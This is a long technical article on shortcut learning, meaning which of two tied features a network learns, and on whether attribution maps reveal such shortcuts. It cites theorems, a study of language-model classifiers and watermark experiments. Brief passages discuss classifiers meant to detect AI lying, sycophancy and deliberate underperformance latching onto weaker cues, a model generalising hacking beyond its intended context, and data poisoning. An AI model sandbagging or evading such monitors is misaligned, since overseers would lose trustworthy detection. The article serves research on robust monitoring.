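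Researchers built a dataset with one simple feature, which separated the classes at a single cut-off, and 49 complicated features, which separated them only when the values were divided into five intervals. Each feature predicted the label perfectly by itself. Networks of three different designs used only the simple feature. They still separated the classes perfectly when the researchers shuffled the values of all 49 complicated features, but their accuracy fell to chance when the simple feature was shuffled. The result was the same with 249 complicated features. The networks were able to learn the complicated features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one.

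In another dataset, the simple feature could classify only 95% of the examples correctly, while each complicated feature could classify all of them. Networks trained on this data still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95% on new examples. Here the bias did lower accuracy on an ordinary test set, but a team would have noticed only if it had known that 100% was possible.

Shah and colleagues also paired handwritten zeros with photographs of cars and handwritten ones with photographs of trucks, pairings that Lee and colleagues later used too. Four standard image networks learned only the digits, although one of them scored 95.4% when trained to classify the photographs alone.

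A feature's size can't fully explain why training favours it. Shah and colleagues proved that, in a network with one hidden layer, gradient descent relies almost entirely on a feature that separates the classes with a single cut-off when the other feature divides them into three intervals. This holds even if the gap between the classes is much smaller in the simpler feature. Such heavy reliance may depend on a large difference in complexity. In the beer reviews, where both features were opinions about a beer, BERT used some of each even when the two were perfectly correlated.

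### The XOR theorem, phase by phase

Many proofs in this area, including those of Hermann and colleagues and Pezeshki and colleagues, use the neural tangent kernel, an approximation in which a very wide network's internal features hardly change during training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses it to show that, early in training, a network learns a frequent, strong secondary feature faster than the intended one. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse the training of a two-layer ReLU network from random starting weights without this approximation.

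Each input has d coordinates, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two coordinates differ and −1 if they are the same. This rule, exclusive or (XOR), is the intended feature, which the theorem calls the signal. Neither coordinate alone helps predict the label. The third coordinate is the secondary feature, and it equals the label with probability 1 − λ, so λ is the share of conflict cases. The remaining coordinates are random. Each neuron applies ReLU to a weighted sum of the coordinates and multiplies the result by an output weight. The network's score is the average over all neurons.

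The first phase lasts only about √(log d / d)/η steps. By its end, every neuron's weight on the secondary feature has the same sign as its output weight. So neurons that raise the score respond more strongly when the secondary feature is +1, and neurons that lower the score respond more strongly when that feature is −1.

In the next phase, which takes about log(log d)/η steps, this weight grows exponentially. If w_sp is its size, w_sig the size of the neuron's weights in the direction of the XOR signal and θ the size of the starting weights, then up to constant factors

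growth of w_sp per step ≈ η(w_sp + θ)

growth of w_sig per step ≤ η(w_sig + θ · (log d)^C / √d)

where C is a constant. Both can grow in proportion to their size, but the secondary feature also gets a much larger constant push. It correlates with the label directly, so it affects every neuron from the beginning. A neuron gets a push towards XOR only to the extent that its random starting weights already point that way, and with many dimensions they hardly do. By the end of this phase the network's prediction almost always equals the secondary feature.

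The last phase takes up most of the training. Ordinary examples now have a margin of about γ and conflict cases a margin of about −γ, where γ is half the average of w_sp² over the neurons. As γ rises, the secondary feature grows more slowly:

growth of w_sp per step ≈ η · w_sp · (1 − λ − 1/(1 + e^(−γ)))

The signal does not catch up in the meantime, because the bound on its proportional growth now contains the factor e^(−γ). This resembles gradient starvation, except that here the network's internal features change. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, with high probability, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the conflict cases as d increases. By then the network has trained on roughly as many examples as it would have needed to learn XOR if the secondary feature were absent.

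The conflict cases do work against the easier feature. The network gets them wrong with high confidence, so each one has nearly its full effect on the weights, while the effect of each ordinary example shrinks. The two effects balance when γ = log((1 − λ)/λ), which is about 3.9 if 2% of the examples are conflict cases. The theorem avoids this balance point by assuming a nearly perfect correlation, with λ much smaller than 1/log d, so conflict cases must become rarer as the number of dimensions grows. It also assumes new examples at every step, so the network can't memorise the conflict cases as a real network might.

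Preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the signal when correlations are weaker. In simulations with 100 dimensions and a large enough λ, the weights on the secondary feature grew, overshot the balance point and shrank again. Several neurons then began to learn XOR after about 500 steps. The network retained the secondary feature, with some neurons specialising in it and others in the signal.

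LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed an idealised single neuron, in which the signal grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ)

once the secondary feature has reached its balance point. This rate is about 0.40 with 10% conflict cases, 0.09 with 1% and 0.014 with 0.1%. It falls to zero as the conflict cases disappear, so under a perfect tie longer training would not help this neuron. A proof for a whole network at a fixed λ is still missing.

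### The effect of batch size

Training usually computes each step from a small random batch of examples, and the batch size may also influence which feature the model comes to rely on. It makes no difference in the two-weight classifier, because every example pushes the weights in the same direction. Li and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population, to argue that batch size matters in larger networks.

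In one game-theoretic model, each training example is a player with two strategies: to train a part of the network that detects the intended feature, or one that detects the secondary feature. A player's payoff is the drop in its own loss, and strategies with higher payoffs spread. The population is stable if every player uses the intended feature, and also if every player uses the secondary one. The first outcome can give the higher payoff, but the secondary feature is the safer choice for a player that doesn't know what the others will do. If every training step uses the whole training set, each player faces the same average of all the others, and the population settles on the secondary feature. In small batches, some players happen to meet mostly others that use the intended feature. That strategy then has the higher payoff and, under the model's assumptions, eventually takes over.

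These assumptions are strong, because the two parts of the network must already exist and be largely separate. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their model of small batches is only approximate. They found some evidence of separate parts in a small network trained on coloured digits, where three neurons in the last hidden layer were enough to identify the digit class and a fourth was enough to identify the colour.

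Their evidence on batch size comes from similar data, in which colour matched the label 90% of the time. Smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias, and adding random noise to the images increased it. In one comparison, a network trained on the whole training set at every step scored 97.1% on ordinary test images, and one trained in batches of 128 scored 98.1%. Colour alone would have given 90%, so both networks must also have used the digits. The test included few images whose colour conflicted with the label, so the one-point difference is weak evidence of how much either network relied on colour.

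LaBonte and Muthukumar also train their network in batches, and it still eventually learns the secondary feature. This need not contradict Li and colleagues, because the theorem requires batches so large that they hardly differ from one another.

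## Which of two tied features a language model follows

Most of the explanations so far come from small networks and artificial data, where researchers could set the size or complexity of each feature. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of text before it is trained to classify, so it's hard to predict whether "written in Spanish" will be easier for it to use than "contains a lie". A 2026 study from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this by tying features together in pairs, training a model on each pair, and checking which feature the model had used.

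### 1,326 contests

The study covers 37 yes-or-no features of a text. Many concern style, such as whether a passage is in Spanish or English, or sounds confident or hedged. Some concern content, such as whether a passage states something false, gives harmful advice, or goes along with a user's mistaken claim (sycophancy). Nine are mechanical marks, including a planted word ("walnut"), all capital letters, and leetspeak, which replaces some letters with digits, such as "e" with 3.

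Of the 666 possible pairs of features, 663 allow all four combinations. For language and code, class X contained Spanish code and class Y contained English prose, so the two features were perfectly tied. The conflict cases are Spanish prose and English code, and the trained model sorted them by language. Training was repeated with the opposite pairing, English code against Spanish prose. Each of the 663 pairs can be tied in these two ways, which makes 1,326 contests.

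The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model with 1.7 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. The author turned it into a classifier in two ways. One was fine-tuning, which continues the training of all the model's weights. In a prompt with each passage, the author told the model that the passage belonged to category X or category Y and asked for the letter. The letters were arbitrary, so the model could learn the categories only from the examples.

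The other method keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a probe on its activations, averaged over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the passage. Here the probes are the classifiers being tested, whereas an auditor would use a probe to examine a model that somebody else has trained.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the passages, and a short program added most of the mechanical marks. Both classes drew on the same list of topics, so topic did not predict class. Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then checked that each passage had the intended features. The author matched passage lengths in the conflict cells but not in the training cells, so length may have been an extra clue during training. This doesn't seem to have mattered much, since length predicted the winning feature only 53% of the time.

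The author designed the experiments and wrote the report, but AI systems ran most of the experiments. Nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author read the AI's write-ups to see whether the designs made sense, ran an automated reviewer, and spot-checked that the code reproduced the main numbers. The author thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct. The generated passages are the greatest worry because the author looked at only some of them. No independent replication or detailed reply seems to have appeared, so the figures below rest on this one project.

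### A rating for each feature

To score a contest, the author used log-odds. If a classifier gives an answer the probability p, the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), in units called nats. Zero means the classifier is undecided, and 3 nats means odds of about 20 to 1. For features A and B, the feature difference is

D(A, B) = ½ · (log-odds of following A on "only A" + log-odds of following A on "only B")

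where each term is an average over the passages in that cell. D is positive if the classifier follows A and negative if it follows B.

For example, in a contest between emotional tone and lying, the training data tied an emotional tone to false statements and a flat tone to true ones. One conflict passage describes the human skeleton accurately but in gushing language, and the classifier labelled it "emotional" at 10.4 nats. The other is a dry account of ocean tides in which every sentence is false, and the classifier labelled it "not emotional" at 5.6 nats. The classifier followed the tone both times, and these two passages alone would give a feature difference of (10.4 + 5.6)/2 = 8.0 nats, or odds of about 3,000 to 1.

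Averaging the two cells cancels any preference for one letter that doesn't depend on the passage, because that preference raises one term and lowers the other by the same amount. But averaging also prevents D from identifying every rule a classifier might have learned. A classifier that requires both features would reject both conflict passages, so it would follow B in one cell and A in the other, and D could be zero even if the classifier was very confident. The same problem arises if the classifier accepts passages with either feature. Such rules would leave a large gap between the two cells, but the median gap was only 1.3 nats, so they were probably uncommon.

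The study's main finding is that a single number for each feature, its *feature strength*, predicts these differences approximately:

D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

The strengths work like Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected result of a game. They are the 37 numbers that best fit the measured differences by least squares. Only the differences between strengths matter, because adding 5 to every strength would leave all the predictions unchanged.

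In another pair of example passages, a classifier followed first-person voice over lying by 8.8 and 8.0 nats, an average of 8.4. If lying is assigned a strength of 0, the four passages put emotional tone at 8.0 and first-person voice at 8.4. The classifier should then favor voice over tone by only 0.4 nats. Four passages are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how the ratings predict a preference between two features from comparisons of each with a third.

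### How well the ratings predict

The ratings were tested by leaving out one pair at a time, recalculating the strengths from the other pairs, and predicting the missing result. The table gives the results, where R² is the share of the variation in D that the predictions account for. The last row compares the ranking in Qwen3-1.7B with those in four other models, on a scale where 1 means an identical order.

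| | Fine-tuned model | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| R² on pairs left out | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Rank correlation with other models | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

These are strong results for such a simple formula, but the test covers only new pairings of features that already had ratings from dozens of other contests. A team with a feature outside the 37 would first have to run its own contests to rate it. Simpler explanations did worse, with topic and paragraph layout predicting the winner no better than chance. A predictor that used only the words in the passages was right about 67% of the time, which the author attributes to pairs such as Spanish and English that have different vocabularies.

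The four other models were two larger versions of Qwen3 (with 8 and 32 billion weights), Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, and OLMo-2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. This check used only 100 pairs, and the description of it is inconsistent, giving 37 features in one place and an earlier set of 21 in another. The fine-tuned rankings agreed least for the 32-billion-weight model, at 0.82, but the uncertainty is too large to attribute this to its size.

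The ratings also predicted which feature models followed when they were trained to behave differently for each class instead of naming it. For example, a model might learn to write cheerfully for one class and gloomily for the other. On conflict cases, the behaviour followed the same feature as the classifier in every pair whose features clearly differed in strength. The average score was +0.80 on a scale from −1 to +1, meaning the models followed that feature about 90% of the time. Reward models, which learn to score outputs from people's preferences, followed the same ranking when the quality of a text was tied to its style.

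This could matter for a model that learns to hack computers when instructed. If the instruction appears only in cybersecurity exercises, the model may learn to hack whenever a task looks like such an exercise. The study left reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, to later work. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines the related question of why some traits become more common during such training.

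### Where one number is not enough

The strength of two tied features doesn't fully determine which one the model learns, because reversing the correlation between them can change the result. When fine-tuned on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones, the model learned mood, but when fine-tuned on confident, sad passages against hedged, happy ones, it learned confidence. The same kind of reversal occurred when sycophancy competed with hedging or with remarks in parentheses. Reversals usually occurred when the two features were correlated in the model's activations, but some correlated pairs showed no reversal, and the author found no rule that explained the difference. Almost all the reversals were in fine-tuned models.

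The ratings are also less useful when two features are close in strength. About 40% of the fine-tuning runs on nearly even pairs ended with a model that gave the same letter for almost every passage and so used neither feature. An ordinary test would catch this failure, because accuracy falls to chance. With such pairs, retraining on the same data also sometimes changed which feature the model learned, and an ordinary test wouldn't catch that.

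With six tied features instead of two, probes and fine-tuned models agreed less on which feature to follow, and their agreement depended on which layer the activations came from. Members of real classes often share more than two features, so a ranking based on pairs of features may not hold for them.

### Why probes and fine-tuned models differ

The probe results are close to what simple geometry predicts. Suppose the averaged activations are a baseline c, plus a vector a if feature A is present and minus a if it is absent, and likewise b for feature B. The two training classes then have the means c + a + b and c − a − b. A strongly regularised linear probe, meaning one whose training keeps its weights small, points roughly along the difference between these means, which is the direction a + b. For an input with only feature A, the score relative to the baseline is

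(a − b) · (a + b) = |a|² − |b|²

So the probe follows whichever feature moves the activations further, as the two-weight classifier followed the larger input. The formula is already a difference between two ratings, with |a|² as the strength. Reversing the correlation replaces b with −b, which doesn't change the result. This may be why the probes showed hardly any of the reversals found in fine-tuned models.

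As this account predicts, the planted random string, capital letters and leetspeak each had about the strength in the probes that their effect on the activations would suggest. The match isn't exact, because features don't add up perfectly and averaging discards the order of the tokens. Still, if the activations behave roughly this way, a rating system for probes has to work. There is no such derivation for fine-tuned models, so the success of the ratings there is more informative.

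The two sets of strengths have a rank correlation of only 0.63. The correlation was 0.87 on the earlier set of 21 features, and most of the disagreement comes from features added later, especially the mechanical marks and the safety-related features. Many of the marks were far stronger in fine-tuning than expected from their effect on the averaged activations. A planted word that appears once in a 150-word passage has little effect on the passage's average, but fine-tuning can teach the model to detect that word and carry the information to the point where it answers.

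The author offers this only as a likely explanation, but one measurement supports it. Each feature's effect on activations at the final token of the prompt, just before the model answers, predicts the fine-tuning strengths much better than the average over the passage does, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.63. In three of the other models, probes trained at that token also came closer to the fine-tuning ranking than probes trained on the average.

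Which feature a probe follows also depends on the layer it reads. The language feature was strong in the early layers and strongest in the last ones, but dropped sharply in between. The feature for whether a passage argues for a position showed the opposite pattern, rising almost to the top in the middle layers. This would make sense if those layers represent a text's purpose more than its surface form. Two probes trained on the same examples could therefore follow different features only because they read different layers.

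### Why lying and sycophancy rank so low

Leetspeak and language were among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. This is a problem for anyone training a classifier to detect bad behaviour in AI systems. If every sycophantic reply in the training set goes to a user who is looking for validation, the classifier may learn to recognise such users and miss sycophancy towards everyone else. If a team has to artificially produce examples of a model deliberately underperforming, the classifier may learn to detect signs of the artificial process instead.

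The immediate reason the probes make little use of these features is that they hardly change the activations. Lying, sycophancy and AI self-reference ranked near the bottom at every layer, while harmfulness's rank varied more in the middle layers. It is less clear why fine-tuned models also make little use of them. Leetspeak is visible in almost every word, but no particular word shows that a sentence is false. To use lying as a feature, a model has to compare the passage with what it has learned about the world, and a model with 1.7 billion weights may do this badly.

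Subtle examples do not fully explain the losing feature's weakness. Some passages were rewritten to make that feature as intense as possible, for instance by turning every sentence into an outrageous lie, as in the account of the tides. Across all the features that could be intensified, the rewriting moved probes towards the losing feature by 0.22 nats on average and changed the winner in one of 663 contests. It moved fine-tuned models by 3.7 nats, which reversed 58% of the near ties but not the decisive contests, where the gap was still 10 to 30 nats.

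Model size mattered more for some of these features. In Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model with 27 billion weights, all the safety-related features were stronger after fine-tuning. Harmfulness gained a lot, but the others gained less and most remained weak. The probes improved less than the fine-tuned models. A larger model therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, at least up to this size, which is well below that of the leading models.

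### Naming the intended feature

The labels X and Y don't indicate which feature matters, but a prompt can. The author repeated the fine-tuning with prompts that described one feature and instructed the model to ignore every other property of the text. For numerical density, the instruction was to answer X if the passage was full of specific figures and Y if it had essentially none. The comparison was a neutral prompt of the same form.

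Naming a feature in the prompt moved the fine-tuned model towards that feature in the large majority of the 1,326 combinations of pair and named feature. This was usually true even when the feature had been losing, although the shift wasn't always enough to make it win. The model followed some of the strongest features less when the prompt named them, perhaps because they had so little room to gain. Naming worked well even for lying with the 27-billion-weight model, so that model could recognise lies well enough to classify by them, although it had usually followed the other feature when both fitted the examples equally well.

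Naming the feature barely affected the probes, even though the instruction came before the passage and the model could use it while processing the passage. The activations on the passage hardly changed. The instruction seems to affect which information the model uses to answer, not how it represents the text. A probe that averages over the passage uses only that representation, so an instruction can't do much to redirect it.

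### Breaking the tie with data

Labelled examples in which the two features conflict make the unintended rule wrong on some of the training data, while a prompt can only describe the intended feature. The author added examples of both kinds of conflict, labelled according to the weaker feature. For both fine-tuned models and probes, the effect depended on the number of these counterexamples, not their share of the training set. If this holds more widely, a larger training set wouldn't need proportionally more counterexamples.

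This can be consistent with the XOR model, where learning slowed as conflict cases became a smaller share of the data. For the idealised neuron that LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed, reducing that share from 1% to 0.1% changes the growth rate per conflict case by a factor of only about 1.5.

A team can often find conflict cases of one kind but not the other. To test this situation, the author trained on three of the four cells and held out the last. With code as the intended feature, the training set would contain Spanish code and English code in one class and English prose in the other. As with the single desert cow, these examples also fit an "A or B" rule. "Code or Spanish" classifies them as well as "code" does, and the two rules differ only on Spanish prose, the held-out cell.

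Adding the third cell moved nearly every pair towards the intended feature, by 10 to 20 nats, and in 69% of cases the model also classified the fourth cell correctly. The direction depends on the labels in the added cell, so extra data can also strengthen the wrong feature. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a task and an identifying mark always occur together, adding clean examples without the mark can make a model connect an unwanted behaviour with the mark.

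In the Redwood study, adding the third cell failed systematically when the secondary feature was more than about 12.7 nats stronger than the intended one. Most of the failures involved lying and the other safety-related behaviours. Adding the third cell also made almost no difference when the secondary feature was a change to the whole text, such as leetspeak.

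## Attribution maps: which pixels or words counted

The Redwood experiments used conflict cases to find out which feature a model had followed. An auditor without conflict cases can still examine how a classifier handles ordinary inputs, most commonly with attribution maps, which score each pixel or word. If the map for a cow photograph is bright on the grass, the classifier may be using the grass. The reliability of that inference depends on how the method computes the scores.

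### From a prediction to a heatmap

The simplest method covers one square of a picture at a time and records how much the class score changes. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (2022), an interactive article, demonstrates this on a classifier trained on pictures in which every cat picture had a watermark. Covering the watermarked corner changes the prediction from cat to dog. With smaller squares, the corner no longer stands out, because the method covers only one square at a time. The method is also slow, because the classifier has to run again for every square.

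Gradient methods score all the pixels at once. For a class score f and a pixel xᵢ, the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. Training uses the same kind of calculation to find how the loss depends on each weight. Here the weights stay fixed, and the calculation continues back to the input. The map often shows the size of each gradient but not its sign.

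A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a feature, which can differ from how much the feature contributed. Suppose the two-weight classifier has weights 1 and 3 and receives inputs 1 and 3. Its score is 1·1 + 3·3 = 10. The gradients are the weights, 1 and 3, but the features contribute 1 and 9. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives the correct contributions in this case.

For a nonlinear classifier, that product can fail too. The rule "A or B" can be written as f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. When both are present, a slight change to either one leaves the score at 1. Both gradients, and therefore both products, are zero, even though removing both features would lower the score to 0.

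Integrated gradients solve this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′, such as a black picture, to the actual input x. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the formula as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In practice, a program averages the gradient over perhaps 100 points on the path. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's scores for the input and the baseline. In the example, with a baseline of (0, 0), the model's score rises during the first half of the path and then stays at 1. Each feature has a gradient of 1 for half the path, so each gets an attribution of ½.

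The rule "A and B", written as max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0), stays at 0 for the first half of the path and rises during the second. Each feature also gets an attribution of ½. For an input that contains both features, integrated gradients therefore give the same map whether the classifier's rule is "A and B" or "A or B".

The map also depends on the baseline. A pixel with the same value in the input and the baseline scores zero, even if the classifier relies on it. With a black baseline, the black parts of an object can't show up on the map.

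Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network. Each neuron divides its share, called relevance, among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to what they contributed. In the notation of Lapuschkin and colleagues,

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, typically its activation times the connecting weight. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output score.

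Variants of LRP include LRP-ε, which adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero, and LRP-αβ, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists LRP-ε as equivalent to gradient times input for ReLU networks without constant terms.

### The photographer's tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network already trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The other, an older Fisher vector classifier, summarises local image patterns as a long list of numbers and computes a weighted sum of them. The two classifiers recognised horses about equally well, with average precision scores of 81.6 and 80.5 out of 100.

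The deep network's map marked the horse and rider as most relevant, but the Fisher vector classifier's map was brightest in the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's copyright tag. About 20% of the horse pictures in this widely used collection had such a tag, and the tags had gone unnoticed for years.

When the researchers then removed the tag from the picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added a tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The deep network's prediction hardly changed when they removed the tag.

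*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses this case to argue for explanation methods, claiming that in the extreme case a single test image can be enough to reveal that a classifier is relying on a tag. But this tag was easy to recognize as a shortcut because it was a separate object in a corner away from the horse, and anyone who saw it highlighted would know that it had nothing to do with horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped many maps automatically to find unusual ones, rather than relying on single maps alone.

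### Sharing credit between tied features

Another family of methods uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its players. The players here are the features, and the earnings are the classifier's score. Let v(S) be the expected score when only the features in the set S are known. The method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much v changes when feature i joins:

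φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S contains the features that joined before i. A classifier can't run on half an input, however, so the method has to fill in the unknown features. It can use values that occur in the data together with the known features, which preserves the correlations. Or it can draw values from the data as a whole, which varies each feature independently of the known ones.

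With tied features, this choice determines the result. Let A again stand for the cow and B for the grass. Half the pictures have both features and half have neither. The classifier uses only the grass, so its score is 1 if B is present and 0 otherwise. For a picture of a cow on grass, the expected scores are:

| Known features | Filled in from correlations | Filled in independently |
|---|---|---|
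| None | ½ | ½ |
| A only | 1 | ½ |
| B only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If the method fills in missing features according to their correlation, whichever feature is added first raises the expected score by ½, and the other adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so each gets ¼. The cow therefore gets as much credit as the grass, although the classifier ignores the cow. If the method fills in each missing feature independently, the cow adds nothing in either order and the grass gets the full ½. But to compute the value for the cow alone, the method has to run the classifier on a cow without grass, which never occurs in the data.

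Janzing and colleagues use the same example with the roles of the features reversed, and argue for varying features independently. They treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output, whatever caused those inputs in the outside world. They therefore argue that the effect of one input should be measured by setting it through intervention and leaving the others at their usual distribution. A feature that the classifier ignores then always gets an attribution of zero. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) makes the same point with two features that are correlated but not always equal.

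Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for preserving the correlations. A network may behave erratically on feature combinations unlike its training data, and an explanation based on those combinations would describe that erratic behaviour. They tested this by training a detector to find unusual data points. Each point had 20 features, and in the unusual ones the first five broke the pattern of the rest. When features were varied independently, the five largest scores failed to match those five features in a quarter of cases with little noise and in two thirds with more. Preserving the correlations led to far fewer errors.

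In their second example, Frye and colleagues took a network that predicts income from census data and trained it further, with a penalty for depending on a person's sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. The credit for sex fell to zero when the features were varied independently, but the two networks' explanations stayed similar when the correlations were preserved. Frye and colleagues regard the zero as a way to hide bias, since other features can carry the same information. By Janzing and colleagues' argument, the zero would be correct, because the new network no longer responds to that input.

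Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that each version suits a different purpose. They trained a model to predict deaths from health-survey data without body mass index. When they preserved the correlations, body mass index still got credit, because it is correlated with features such as waist circumference. For a model of loan defaults, independent variation was more useful for identifying which of an applicant's details to change to reduce the predicted risk. But preserving the correlations worked better for finding the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated drug response, because the aim there was to learn about the genes rather than the model.

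Frye and colleagues point out that when an attribution method preserves correlations, it gives the same explanation for any two models that agree on all realistic data. They count this as an advantage, but it means that an auditor looking for a shortcut can't use the method to tell which of two features a model relies on if the two always occur together. If the cow and the grass always appear together, the rules "cow", "grass", "cow and grass" and "cow or grass" agree on every picture in the data, so the method assigns the cow and the grass half the credit each under all four rules.

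Varying the features independently distinguishes the rule "A" from the rule "B", because it creates the missing cases where the two features conflict. It doesn't distinguish "A and B" from "A or B", because both rules give each feature an attribution of ¼ for a picture of a cow on grass. It also doesn't show whether the classifier would treat a real photograph of a cow on sand the same way it treats an artificial mixture of two pictures.

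Other proposals don't remove this difficulty. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* keeps the interventions but restricts them to realistic inputs. If two features are perfectly correlated, this excludes the inputs where they conflict. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also credits a feature for its effects through other features, which requires knowing how the features influence one another. Sarpong and Commey note that the two basic versions are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent, and recommend that researchers report which one they used.

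### Watermarks with and without meaning

The horse classifier's map highlighted a tag that the classifier used. To test whether a map reveals such use, researchers also need maps from classifiers for which the tag has no meaning. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Feature salience* with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs.

They added a translucent watermark to some pictures. In the class-dependent version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had it. In the balanced version, half of each class had it, so it gave no information about the class. A third version had no watermarks. For each version, they trained 25 small image networks, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

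The table shows the networks' average AUROC on all three kinds of test data. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture, so 0.5 is chance.

| Watermarks in training | Class-dependent test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-dependent | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

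The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 confirms that the networks trained on class-dependent watermarks had learned a shortcut. A useful map should look different for these networks than for those trained on balanced watermarks, which had not learned it.

Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two forms of LRP, to test pictures with and without the watermark. For each map they calculated

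relative importance = average score of the watermark's pixels / average score of all pixels

using the scores' absolute values. The result was around 2 for pictures with a watermark and around 1 for the same pictures without it, however the network had been trained. The presence of the watermark in the test picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in relative importance (R² from .45 to .67), depending on the method. Whether the training watermarks had been class-dependent or balanced explained at most 3% (R² ≤ .03).

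The small difference went in the expected direction for every method, and was slightly easier to see for LRP-αβ. But the watermark scored highest in the maps for networks trained without any watermarks, so an auditor who took the brightest watermark as a sign of the strongest shortcut would have picked networks that couldn't have learned one. Including these networks raised the share of variation explained by training to between 8% and 31%, which means the maps depended at least partly on what the networks had learned.

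An edge-detection filter, which uses no classifier, also marked the watermark. In another test, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding, so that bright pixels had low numbers, and retrained the networks. The networks classified images about as accurately as before, but LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP, a Shapley-based method, now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated gradients did the same for two of the three groups of networks. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in the formula probably accounts for part of this, because pixels with low numbers tend to get low scores when the baseline is all zeros.

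A second experiment changed the overall brightness of pictures of animals and vehicles. The AUROC of networks that had learned to associate brightness with the class fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when the researchers broke the correlation. Four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brighter pictures, regardless of the training data.

Clark and colleagues conclude that these maps mainly reflect how conspicuous something is in the test picture. Some of the maps could still be partly right that the watermark affected the score, because a network trained without watermarks may still react to one, and the table shows that such networks did worse on pictures with watermarks. But an auditor couldn't tell from a bright watermark on a map whether the network had learned to associate it with a class.

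The edits still show that the classifier relied on the horse tag, because removing the tag and adding it changed the answers. But it is now doubtful that the map detected this reliance. The tag might have been bright on the map simply because it was conspicuous in the picture, and the map might have looked the same if the classifier had learned to ignore the tag. Even so, the map was a good reason to try the edits.

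Some evidence favours the maps. In the horse study, the deep network's map centred on the horse and rider, although the tag was just as visible. The comparison with the other classifier isn't clean, because the two had different designs and the researchers used different LRP rules for them. Google PAIR compared networks trained with a watermark on all of the cat pictures or on none, and the strongest gradients fell mostly inside the watermark only for networks trained with it. Clark and colleagues didn't test plain gradients, and they used a weaker correlation, one network design and default settings. Tuning a method might improve its maps, but they object that this usually requires knowing in advance which features matter.

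Attribution maps can also miss evidence that comes from a feature's absence. If a network has learned that dogs have watermarks, a missing watermark is evidence for "cat". Clark and colleagues' maps hardly marked the empty area, even when the watermark always appeared in the same place. Google PAIR also found that few maps marked the empty corner when a network mistook a cat without a watermark for a dog.

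### Two words in the right order

When researchers insert a shortcut into text, they know exactly which words a map should mark. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added two nonsense tokens to some of the film reviews in a training set. They labeled these reviews negative if one token came before the other, and positive if the order was reversed. Other reviews received only one of the tokens and kept their original labels. Neither token was informative alone, so counting the words in each class would not have revealed the shortcut.

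Bastings and colleagues trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text in sequence. Both got almost every label right on test reviews containing the two tokens, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, so BERT and the LSTM must have used the tokens and their order. The researchers then measured each map's precision, the share of its two top-ranked words that were inserted tokens. The table gives results for short reviews. LIME, the last method, removes random words many times and fits a linear formula to the changes in the score.

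| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 1.00 | 0.51 |
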